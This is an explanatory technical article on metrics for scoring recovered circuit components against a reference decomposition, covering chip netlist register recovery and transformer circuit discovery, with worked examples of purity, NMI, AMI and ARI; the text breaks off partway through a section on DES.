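# Metrics for scoring recovered circuit components against a reference decomposition

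## What is recovered, and what it is compared with

Circuit recovery is the search for the functional parts of a computing system whose small elements are all visible but not labeled by the part they belong to. Two research fields do this. Hardware reverse engineers start from the logic gates of a chip and look for the registers, adders and controllers its designers had in mind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, start from a trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and look for the few components that carry out one task. Both groups test their methods on cases where researchers already have a division into parts that they take as correct, called the reference decomposition, or reference for short. A metric then gives a number for how closely the recovered parts match the reference.

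### From a design to a sea of gates

A chip designer writes text in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text contains modules, which are groups of gates that the designer wrote as one functional unit, such as an adder. It also contains registers (also called words), which hold values of several bits. A synthesis program translates the text into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and storage cells and the wires between them. Most storage cells are flip-flops, which hold one bit each, so a 32-bit register becomes 32 flip-flops. The netlist need not show that these flip-flops belong to the same register.

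Rao and Sisco (2024), in *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, work through a small case, a 3-bit counter. On each clock tick with counting enabled, the lowest bit flips, the middle bit flips if the lowest was 1, and the highest bit flips if both of the others were 1. In the netlist the counter is three flip-flops and some gates that compute:

- next r₀ = NOT r₀
- next r₁ = r₀ XOR r₁
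- next r₂ = (r₀ AND r₁) XOR r₂

Rao and Sisco recover the register in two steps. They first group the flip-flops that share an enable signal, the wire that permits a flip-flop to take a new value. They then order the bits by dependency. Here r₂ depends on r₀ and r₁, and r₁ depends on r₀, so only one order is possible. If a register's bits never influence one another, every order gives the same behaviour, and the original order cannot be recovered. The metrics for groupings score only the first step, whether the right flip-flops were put together.

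A netlist is flattened once its module boundaries and names are gone. Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues (2021), in *GNN-RE*, explain that design tools flatten netlists because they can optimise more when they process several sub-circuits together. This optimisation also makes the old boundaries harder to find. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, describe synthesis tools that merge logic across module boundaries and duplicate whole sub-circuits when one signal has to drive many gates. They analysed a chip that controls vibration feedback in the iPhone 7, whose netlist had 5,046 gates, including 1,342 flip-flops. Before they could look for structure, they removed 594 buffers (gates that only pass a signal on) and 353 duplicates.

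That netlist is small compared with the system-on-chip of about 22,000 flip-flops on which Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) tested their register-recovery method in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) describes the analyst's usual starting point as a netlist with no module hierarchy, no names for gates or signals, and no record of the synthesis options.

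*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, divides netlist analysis into four steps. Analysts partition the gates into groups, identify what each group does, recover the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and work out what that algorithm is for in the device. Most published methods and most of the scores address the first two steps. A partitioning method may look for whole functional cores, for single words, or only for the boundary between control logic and the data path (the part of the chip that carries and transforms values). The same flip-flop can belong to a 32-bit word, a processor core and the data path. A reference decomposition has to use one of these levels, and a method that finds correct groups at another level will score badly against it.

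### A transformer as a graph

*Highway to HAL* (2019) describes the common practice of representing a netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. A transformer has no such wires, so researchers must decide what to use as nodes and edges.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. The model's components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately. In the standard picture, given in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), every component reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. A later component therefore reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs, and each term in that sum can count as a separate connection, even between components many layers apart. These connections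 are the edges of the computational graph, and the heads and MLP layers are its nodes.

The number of edges in this graph, and therefore any score that counts them, depends on how the model is divided into nodes and inputs. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP layer. This total counts three separate inputs to every head (the query, key and value, which together determine where the head looks and what it copies). The heads then have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLP layers 1,014 and the final output 157. With a single input per head, the same model has 11,611 edges. Researchers can also treat each neuron or token position as a separate node, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

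A transformer circuit is a subset of the model's nodes and edges that researchers credit with performing one task. In the commonly used Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. Conmy and colleagues ran their search algorithm, ACDC, on this task and recovered 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

Definitions of a circuit differ in ways that matter for scoring. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. Seth and colleagues define it as the subgraph causally responsible for the behaviour, which seems stricter, since a sufficient subgraph may contain parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and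 they accept that the result will vary with how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures success. A register, by contrast, was declared by a designer, and the declaration can be looked up.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters for a task by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) and observing how the model's answer changes. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another input, usually a corrupted prompt that lacks the clue the task depends on. For Greater-Than, a corrupted prompt can use 1501 as the starting year, so almost any ending is valid.

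Suppose a head outputs 9 on the 1517 prompt and 7 on the 1501 prompt. Zero ablation removes all 9 units, while resample ablation removes only the 2 that depend on the year. If later layers rely on this head always supplying about 7, zero ablation will damage the model and make the head look important for comparing years, although most of the damage has nothing to do with years.

Conmy and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with a related argument for resampling, that zeros and means take a model too far from the activations it could actually have. They themselves prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. But in their experiments on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with resampled activations and recovered the reference perfectly with zeros. Resampling also needs a suitable corrupted partner for every prompt, and Seth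 and colleagues see constructing such pairs from ordinary data as a practical bottleneck.

Ablation also lets researchers run a circuit alone. Conmy and colleagues first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation. They then run it on the original prompt, overwriting each edge outside the circuit with its stored value while the edges inside carry newly computed values. Because each edge is overwritten separately, one later component can receive a head's current output while another receives its stored output. Keeping a set of edges is therefore stricter than keeping every outgoing edge of the nodes they start from.

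### Four kinds of output

Some methods, including those for register recovery, return a partition, which divides elements into groups so that each element is in exactly one group. Albartus and colleagues assign every flip-flop to one group, and flip-flops that fit nowhere get a group to themselves. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) produces the same kind of output but also uses the physical positions of the flip-flops on the chip. Because the groups have no names, a metric can't be based on checking whether "group 7" is right. It has to compare the recovered and reference partitions as wholes, or check for each pair of flip-flops whether both partitions put them in the same group. The usual scores are normalized mutual information, purity and the adjusted Rand index.

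Labeling each element is different from grouping elements into components, even though elements with the same label can look like a group. Alrahis and colleagues train a neural network to label every gate as part of an adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator or control logic. *ReIGNN* (2021) sorts registers into control and data. The reference gives the correct label for each element, so these methods can be scored by accuracy over all elements and by precision and recall for each label. (Precision is the share of what a method returned that is in the reference; recall is the share of the reference that the method returned.) However, labels don't separate two parts of the same type. One of Alrahis and colleagues' test sets consists of designs in which two adders feed a multiplier. A method could label every gate there correctly without showing where one adder ends and the other begins.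 A partition can separate the two adders without identifying them as adders.

Circuit discovery mostly returns a subset of nodes or edges, or a ranking from which a subset can be selected. Wu and Barez describe the common method, which scores each edge by how much the model's performance changes when only that edge carries its corrupted value, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps either a fixed number of top edges or all those above a threshold. Precision and recall suit a single subset. For a ranking, or a method that gives a different subset at each threshold, a ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve as one number.

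High-ranking edges may not work well together because, as Wu and Barez note, the effect of corrupting two edges at once is generally not the sum of their separate effects. This is a reason to treat a part that can be run as a fourth kind of output and score its behaviour. Faithfulness measures how closely a transformer circuit, run with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike when the same components are removed from both, and minimal if it needs every component it has. These scores compare the circuit with the model it came from, so they do not need a reference decomposition.

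Hardware allows a stronger behavioural test. If an analyst suspects that a group of gates is a multiplier, formal verification can prove that it matches a known multiplier on every possible input. Karadağ and colleagues list a range of techniques for this. A language model has too many possible inputs for such a proof, so faithfulness is an average over sample prompts and comes in degrees.

An ACDC result is a subset of a model's edges that can also be run. Researchers can score which edges it contains or how it behaves when run, and the two scores may conflict.

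### Where references come from

For chips, the usual reference is the designer's names and hierarchy. Albartus and colleagues had the synthesis tool keep readable register names, grouped flip-flops by those names, and hid the names from the method under test. For transformers, researchers can compile a small model from a known program, as with the two tiny models in Conmy and colleagues' tests, or train one specially so that its mechanism is known. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the reference is normally an earlier human analysis, such as the published Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues compared with the 68 edges their method recovered. Any of these references can be wrong or incomplete, and Albartus and colleagues call their name-based groups approximations.

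The fields differ mainly in how they treat the rest of the system. Netlist partitioning assigns every element to a group, even a gate that synthesis has merged from the logic of two modules and that arguably belongs to both. Circuit discovery usually separates one task's components from everything else and does not describe how the remainder is organised. Circuits for different tasks can also share components, as several studies cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues document, so a collection of them would not form a partition of the model.

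This is why the fields cannot simply swap metrics. Suppose the correct circuit for a task has 68 edges out of 32,000. A method that returns nothing classifies 99.8% of the edges correctly but has zero recall, so plain accuracy is close to useless. In a netlist where every gate belongs to some module, no large set of irrelevant gates inflates accuracy. A method can still get a misleadingly high score, for instance by putting each flip-flop in its own group, which gives a perfect purity of 1.

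## Formulas for comparing two partitions

Every score for a grouping starts from the contingency table of the two partitions. This table has a row for each reference group and a column for each recovered group, and each cell holds the number of elements the two groups share. Below, nᵢⱼ is the count in row i and column j, aᵢ is the total of row i (the size of that reference group), bⱼ is the total of column j, and N is the number of elements.

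Take a design with 12 flip-flops in three 4-bit registers, X, Y and Z. Suppose one method finds Z correctly but merges X and Y into a group of eight:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A second method splits every register in half and returns six pairs. Its table has six columns, each with one 2 and two zeros. Two other results take no work to produce: twelve groups of one flip-flop each (singletons) and a single group of twelve. An analyst learns nothing from either, so a useful score should rank both lowest.

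### Purity

Purity matches each recovered group with the reference group most common in it, and counts the share of elements that fit:

purity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ nᵢⱼ

The merged result has a purity of 8/12, or 0.67. Group 1 holds four flip-flops from X and four from Y, so only four of its eight count, while all four in Group 2 count. The halved result and the singletons both have a purity of 1 because each of their groups comes from one register. The single group has a purity of 4/12, or 0.33.

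Purity falls when a method joins flip-flops from different registers, but never when it splits a register. Inverse purity takes the largest cell in each row instead of each column, so it penalizes splits but not merges. It is 1 for the merged result and 0.5 for the halved one.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a partition is the average number of bits needed to state which group a randomly chosen element belongs to:

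H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the elements

The reference has three equal groups, so its entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The entropy is 0.918 bits for the merged result, log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits for the six pairs, log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits for the singletons, and 0 bits for a single group.

Mutual information is the number of bits about the reference that one gains, on average, by learning an element's recovered group:

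I = Σ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂ (N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ)), summed over the non-empty cells

The fraction inside the logarithm is each overlap divided by aᵢbⱼ/N, the overlap that two unrelated partitions would have on average. In the merged table, the fraction is 12 × 4 / (4 × 8) = 1.5 for the X and Y cells and 12 × 4 / (4 × 4) = 3 for the Z cell. Each cell holds a third of the flip-flops, so I = ⅓(0.585 + 0.585 + 1.585) = 0.918 bits. In the halved table, all six cells have a fraction of 3, so I = 1.585 bits. This equals the entropy of the reference because each pair of flip-flops comes from a single register, so knowing a flip-flop's pair is enough to identify its register.

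NMI divides the mutual information by the mean of the two entropies:

NMI = I / ½(H_ref + H_rec)

- Merged: 0.918 / ½(1.585 + 0.918) = 0.73
- Halved: 1.585 / ½(1.585 + 2.585) = 0.76
- Singletons: 1.585 / ½(1.585 + 3.585) = 0.61
- One group: 0, because I = 0

Other denominators also keep the score between 0 and 1. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, list the smaller of the two entropies, the larger, and their geometric mean. For the merged result, dividing by the larger entropy gives 0.58 and dividing by the smaller gives 1. Dividing by the smaller also gives 1 for the halved result and the singletons.

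The arithmetic mean of the two entropies is by far the most common denominator for normalized mutual information (NMI), and it is the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018), which recommends NMI for netlists, uses an equivalent formula that divides twice the mutual information by the sum of the entropies. But the software package *clustering-mi*, by Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, offers five versions of mutual information and six denominators, so a paper that reports only "NMI" doesn't fully specify which formula it used.

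Variation of information (VI) uses the same quantities but subtracts where NMI divides:

VI = H_ref + H_rec − 2I

VI measures, in bits, the information each partition contains that the other doesn't, so 0 is a perfect match. The merged result is 0.67 bits from the reference, the halved result 1.00, the single group 1.58 and the singletons 2.00. Merging therefore scores better than halving on VI but worse on NMI, although both scores are computed from the same three numbers. The singletons have the worst VI despite a respectable NMI.

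### Counting pairs

One can also ask of every pair of flip-flops whether the two belong together. This takes four counts, which Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, uses to write the main pair scores compactly:

- M, all pairs: N(N − 1)/2 = 66
- R, pairs in the same reference group: Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2 = 18
- Q, pairs in the same recovered group: Σ bⱼ(bⱼ − 1)/2
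- T, pairs together in both: Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1)/2

Pairwise precision is T/Q, the share of recovered pairs that are correct. Pairwise recall is T/R, the share of correct pairs that the method recovered. For the merged result Q = 28 + 6 = 34 and T = 18, so precision is 0.53 and recall is 1. For the halved result Q and T are both 6, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.33. Between them the two numbers show the direction of the error, which a single score hides. (The same ratios apply to the edges of a transformer circuit, with edges in place of pairs.)

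The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the partitions agree, whether they put the two elements together or apart:

RI = (T + (M − R − Q + T)) / M

The index gives the merged result 50/66 = 0.76 and the halved result 54/66 = 0.82. However, most pairs in a large design belong apart, and nearly any method will keep them apart. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) warns that the index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable grouping. An unreasonable grouping can also score close to 1. For example, splitting 100 four-bit registers into 400 singletons scores 0.99. In *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023), the method scored 0.99 on pairs in one design while joining only 6% of the pairs that belonged together.

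The adjusted Rand index removes the agreement that would arise by chance. Suppose one shuffles the flip-flops among the recovered groups at random and keeps the group sizes. Each of the Q recovered pairs then has a probability of R/M of falling inside one register, so the expected value of T is RQ/M. ARI measures how far T exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess, with the mean of R and Q as the maximum:

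ARI = (T − RQ/M) / (½(R + Q) − RQ/M)

For the merged result, RQ/M = 18 × 34 / 66 = 9.27, and ARI = (18 − 9.27) / (26 − 9.27) = 0.52. For the halved result, RQ/M = 1.64, and ARI = (6 − 1.64) / (12 − 1.64) = 0.42. The singletons contain no pairs, so T, its expected value, and ARI are all 0. The single group contains every pair, so T equals its expected value of 18, and ARI is again 0.

NMI therefore ranks halving above merging (0.76 to 0.73), while ARI ranks merging above halving (0.52 to 0.42). Halving loses no information about which register a flip-flop came from, so its NMI falls only because it adds one bit of entropy, which the averaging in the denominator reduces to half a bit. But ARI is computed from pairs, and halving separates 12 of the 18 correct pairs, while merging keeps all 18 and adds 16 wrong ones.

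I don't think either order is right in general. An analyst who knows that every register has four bits would have 35 possible ways to split the merged group, but only 15 ways to join the six halves into three registers, which is a point in favour of NMI's order. An analyst who doesn't know the register widths can't narrow the options this way.

The disagreement between NMI and ARI is sharper for a smaller mistake, in which one flip-flop of X is swapped with one of Y and everything else is correct. Ten of the 12 flip-flops are still grouped with the majority of their own register, yet NMI drops to 0.66, lower than for either merging or halving. ARI is 0.54, higher than for either.

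Group size also pulls the scores apart. Pair counting gives equal weight to every pair, and a 32-bit register contains 496 pairs where a 4-bit register contains 6. The large register has eight times as many flip-flops but more than eighty times the influence on recall. Mutual information samples single elements instead. Gates shows that, for partitions close to unrelated, it is roughly

I ≈ ½ Σ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)² / (pᵢpⱼ)

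in units of natural logarithms, where pᵢⱼ is the share of elements in a cell and pᵢpⱼ the share expected by chance. Division by the expected share makes a departure count for more where the expected overlap is small, as it is between two small groups. The approximation does not hold for good recoveries (in the halved example each overlap is three times its chance value, outside the range where the underlying series converges), but it explains the tendency. A method that recovers the wide data registers and scrambles the narrow control registers will usually look better on ARI than on NMI.

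### Correcting mutual information for chance

The correction in ARI is one case of a general recipe. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, write it as

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

Adjusted mutual information (AMI), from Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, applies the recipe to I. With the mean entropy as the maximum, the formula is

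AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H_ref + H_rec) − E[I])

where E[I] is the average mutual information over random shuffles that keep the group sizes.

The correction is necessary because random groups share information with the reference by chance, and smaller groups share more. If the flip-flops are split into six random pairs, each pair has a 3 in 11 chance of falling inside one register, in which case it adds 0.264 bits to I. Otherwise it spans two registers and adds 0.097 bits, because it still rules out the third. The average is 0.143 bits per pair, or 0.858 bits for all six, which is more than half the entropy of the reference and gives an NMI of 0.41. A random division into groups of eight and four gives only 0.159 bits, or an NMI of 0.13.

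Subtracting the chance level gives the halved result an AMI of (1.585 − 0.858) / (2.085 − 0.858) = 0.59 and the merged result an AMI of (0.918 − 0.159) / (1.252 − 0.159) = 0.69. This reverses their order, which now matches the order under ARI. Shuffling singletons changes nothing, so their expected information equals their actual information and their AMI is 0.

| Result | Purity | NMI | AMI | VI (bits) | Rand | Pair precision | Pair recall | ARI |
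|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y merged | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Every register halved | 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two flip-flops exchanged | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Twelve singletons | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.73 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| One group | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |

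A score has a constant baseline if random partitions get the same average value whatever their group sizes. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (2019) treats this as a test that any score should pass and ranks it as arguably the most important property. NMI fails the test because random guesses in the example score 0.13, 0.41 or 0.61 depending only on the group sizes.

The correction for chance depends on which random model is used. Random shuffling with fixed group sizes is standard, but Lippitt and colleagues point out that other models exist, including some that let the number of groups vary, and that the model has to suit the application. The maximum used in the ARI formula is also a choice. Replacing the mean of R and Q with the smaller of the two gives a hierarchical ARI, which equals 1 whenever one partition is a subdivision of the other, so merging and halving both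 score 1. This could help an analyst tell whether a method's groups are wrong or only at a different level from the reference, but it would be a poor sole score for register recovery.

Even when random partitions score zero on average, their scores can spread more widely for some group sizes than for others, so the best of many random attempts will tend to come from particular sizes. Klede, Altstidl and colleagues find that both ARI and AMI have this selection bias, and propose a score based on p-values to remove it. The bias matters most when someone runs a method with many settings and reports the best result.

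*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice between ARI and AMI as an open question and notes that many users report both. Reporting both seems sensible for netlists because register widths vary so much.

### Why many small groups raise NMI

Splitting a recovered group can never reduce its mutual information with the reference. Once every recovered group lies inside a single register, I has reached its maximum of H_ref, and further splitting affects only the denominator, which grows slowly because it depends on a logarithm. For singletons the formula becomes

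NMI = 2H_ref / (H_ref + log₂ N)

This is 0.61 for three registers of 4 bits, 0.87 for 100 registers of 4 bits, and 0.73 for 100 registers of 32 bits. A method that has grouped nothing can therefore get a score that looks good, and that score depends on the design.

Meade and colleagues had good reason to want a better score, since earlier netlist papers counted the complete words found, and a method that merged two words could be credited with finding both. In favor of NMI, they noted that it gives 0 to a single all-inclusive group, and they relied on earlier work for the view that it is suitable "regardless of the entropy of the ground-truth". The singleton formula contradicts this view, because the score for leaving every element in its own group rises with H_ref.

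Mahmoudi and Jemielniak (2024), in *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information*, give a similar example with 40 elements in eight groups of five. Two recovered groups get an NMI of 0.50 and an ARI of 0.215, while forty singletons get 0.72 and 0. They also object that four groups and 27 groups both score about 0.8 on NMI, although four is much nearer to the true eight. That objection is weaker because their ARI figures are also almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.53, so comparing two groups with forty singletons shows the difference between the metrics much more clearly.

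Jerdee and colleagues trace the problem to the contingency table, whose length the standard formula for mutual information leaves out. Mutual information measures how much shorter a message giving the correct register for each flip-flop becomes when the receiver already has the recovered groups. But the receiver can only use those groups with the table. When each flip-flop is in its own group, the table lists the register of every flip-flop, so it contains the whole answer. There are 34,650 ways to assign 12 flip-flops to three registers of four, and the same number of possible tables. If all are equally likely, sending the table takes as many bits as sending the answer, so the recovered groups save nothing.

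Reduced mutual information is the mutual information minus the information needed to encode the contingency table. Newman, Cantwell and Young introduced it in *Improved mutual information measure for clustering, classification, and community detection*, using a code of the same length for every possible table. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024) later gave a more efficient encoding in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables*.

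They also object to the denominator. Because it includes H_rec, a result can score higher than another that carries more information about the reference. They recommend dividing by the reference's own score instead. With ordinary mutual information, however, this removes the small, accidental penalty that the usual denominator places on surplus groups: I/H_ref is 0.58 for the merged result and 1 for both the halved result and the singletons. The two changes therefore have to be made together.

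To see whether this alters conclusions, Jerdee and colleagues scored algorithms for community detection, the search for densely connected groups in a network. They generated artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known groups. One algorithm has a setting that controls how small its groups are. On many networks with fairly few, large groups, the small-group setting found far too many groups, but NMI still scored it highest. The reduced measure gave a higher score to the standard setting, which found too few groups but was closer to the true number. Where the structure was too weak for any algorithm to detect, NMI still gave the small-group setting a high score.

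AMI led to much the same choices as the reduced measure in these tests. The paper still favors the reduced measure, arguing that random shuffles mostly produce tables with evenly spread counts, unlike the table of a roughly correct method. None of the test networks was a netlist, but small groups are enough to cause the bias, and registers are small groups. A comparison of register-recovery methods should therefore report the singleton score next to NMI or use a corrected measure.

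### What the contingency table leaves out

All these scores are computed from the contingency table, which does not include the netlist's wires. In the example with two exchanged flip-flops, the scores are the same whether X and Y are neighbouring registers in one adder or belong to unrelated parts of the chip. Exchanging flip-flops between X and Z instead would also give the same scores. The scores do not depend on whether the misplaced bit is the lowest bit of a counter or the one that unlocks a debug port. A method could also group every flip-flop correctly without showing the analyst how data moves between registers.

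Function is missing as well. A score of 1 leaves open whether Z is a counter, a key register or a buffer.

The formulas also assume that groups don't overlap. Meade and colleagues note that when synthesis merges redundant signals, one signal can end up in two words. It then appears in two rows of the table, the cells add up to more than N, and the shares in the formulas are no longer probabilities. In practice, the person who builds the reference has to assign the shared signal to one group, and a method that assigns it to the other loses points for a defensible answer.

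Network researchers have scores for comparing divisions whose groups overlap. *Followers Are Not Enough*, a study of communities on social networks, rejects variation of information because its communities overlap, and uses a generalized NMI instead. This version treats each group as a yes-or-no variable for whether a given element belongs to it, and the score depends on how well the memberships in one set of groups predict those in the other. McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011), in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms*, found that the popular form of this score could behave unintuitively and corrected its normalization. They compared it with the Omega index, a counterpart of ARI that checks whether each pair of elements shares the same number of groups in both divisions. These scores would also suit transformer circuits that share attention heads.

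## Partition scores in chip reverse engineering

Researchers published netlist-partitioning methods for years without agreeing on how to score them. Meade and colleagues reviewed this work in 2018 and found that most of the evaluations could not have exposed a wrong grouping. One paper described the sizes of the words its method returned but never checked whether they were correct. The developers of the WordRev tool counted the words it found and compared the recovered structures by hand. Subramanyan and colleagues (2014) reported coverage, the share of a circuit that their method assigned to some component, without showing how much of it was correct.

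Tashjian and Davoodi (2015) measured accuracy as the percentage of words that their method found whole or in fragments. But this measure can count every word in a merged group as found. If a circuit has three 4-bit registers, a single group of all twelve flip-flops could score 100% on both coverage and complete words. Meade and colleagues could not tell whether Tashjian and Davoodi had guarded against this.

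### The first comparison with NMI

Meade and colleagues scored four methods with NMI on four netlists: two encryption cores (AES and RSA) and two small processors (MSP430 and MC8051). They took the reference words from the original design code and scored only the flip-flops.

The baseline groups flip-flops by shared control signals, such as enables and resets. REWIND picks an ungrouped flip-flop at random and adds every other one whose input logic is similar enough. REBUS starts from known input words and follows them through the netlist, merging similar signals. REPCA describes each signal with numbers, such as the size of its input logic, and groups signals whose numbers are close. All four methods depend on settings an analyst would have to guess, so the table gives averages over many settings. Where the table shows a range, it covers different search depths.

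| Netlist | Flip-flops | Words | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MC8051 | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| AES | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The last column is not in the paper. It applies the singleton formula to the flip-flop counts and reference entropies that the paper lists. (The entropies must be in natural logarithms, since in bits they would imply implausibly wide words.)

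The baseline falls from 0.90 on RSA, which has 16 words, to 0.19 on AES, which has 405. Word count doesn't fully explain the drop, because MC8051 has fewer words than MSP430 but a lower score. The design's layout is the likely cause for AES. Albartus and colleagues observe that all the flip-flops in an unrolled AES core, which has separate hardware for each round of encryption, share one clock and control signal. Grouping by control signals then produces nearly a single group, and a single group has an NMI of 0.

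Meade and colleagues concluded that REBUS could consistently partition a netlist with modest accuracy. The singleton column casts doubt on this, because on the three larger netlists, REBUS's NMI is within about 0.02 of the score for putting every flip-flop in its own group. REBUS may still have found real words, but its NMI is not evidence of that.

The same problem complicates the interpretation of the settings. On MSP430, REWIND's score rose when flip-flops had to be more similar to be grouped. A stricter threshold puts fewer flip-flops in each word, so the score could drift toward the singleton score of 0.79 even if the method were only grouping less. REPCA had a different handicap on AES. It needs an expected number of words, and it was tested only with values from 4 to 200. The clearest success in the table is the simple baseline on RSA, which scored 0.90 against 0.62 for singletons.

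### DANA and the use of purity

Albartus and colleagues followed the recommendation to use NMI and reported purity next to it.

The DANA method has no thresholds to set. It first reduces the netlist to a graph of flip-flops, with an arrow wherever data can pass from one to another through logic. Nine procedures then merge or split groups of flip-flops. One, for example, merges groups that receive data from the same predecessors. DANA tries every sequence of two procedures, takes a vote among the resulting groupings, and repeats until the outcome stops changing. The vote favours groupings that leave few flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. If an analyst enters expected register sizes, the vote also favours groups of those sizes.

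The authors tested nine open-source designs and synthesized each one twice, once as an ASIC (a chip with fixed logic) and once for an FPGA (a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture). The ASIC results were:

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI | Purity | NMI with sizes | Purity with sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (cipher) | 6,720 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DES (cipher) | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
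| PRESENT (cipher) | 151 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| RSA (cipher) | 8,715 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| edge (processor) | 2,929 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| ibex (processor) | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| open8 (processor) | 208 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| OpenTitan (security chip) | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

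Purity and NMI together show what kind of error DANA made. On SHA-3, purity is almost perfect and NMI is low, so DANA must have split registers without mixing them. It recovered the 1,600-bit state register but broke another long register into a chain of pieces of about 32 bits. DES shows the opposite pattern. In each of the cipher's 16 rounds, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group.

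Synthesis also matters. The FPGA version of SHA-3 scored 0.94 without any size information, against 0.67 for the ASIC version of the same design.

Entering the expected sizes nearly eliminated the DES error. However, those sizes were 64 and 56 bits, which an analyst would enter only after guessing that the chip contained DES. A score obtained with the sizes given therefore partly measures what the analyst already knew.

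Albartus and colleagues argue that the low scores do not mean the output was useless. The DES result shows all 16 rounds in order. The pieces of the SHA-3 register connect only to one another and to the main state register, so an analyst would still recognise them as a unit. Albartus and colleagues conclude that high NMI and high purity together reliably indicate a good recovery, while moderately lower values are not reliable evidence of a good or a poor one. They add that an analyst working on an unknown chip has no score.

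Their work on OpenTitan supports this argument. They located the chip's AES and SHA-256 hardware using only the sizes of the recovered registers and the connections between them, then confirmed the result against the public specification. They had predicted that one message buffer would be a single 512-bit register, but DANA returned sixteen 32-bit registers, which matches the specification. Setting DANA to favour 31-bit registers narrowed their search for the program counter, the register that tracks the processor's current instruction, from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

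The authors knew in advance the sizes of the parts they were searching for, which is a favourable case. The argument is also less convincing for DES if the analyst wants the key, because the grouping does not distinguish the 56 key bits from the 64 data bits within each group of 120 flip-flops.

### Why DES scores 0.84

DANA's NMI of 0.84 is surprisingly high for a method that merged all three registers in every round. The score follows from the register sizes alone. Each of the 16 rounds has 120 flip-flops in three registers, so the reference has 1,920 flip-flops in 48 registers, while DANA returns 16 groups.

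The largest register in each group has 56 of its 120 flip-flops, so purity is 56/120 = 0.47.

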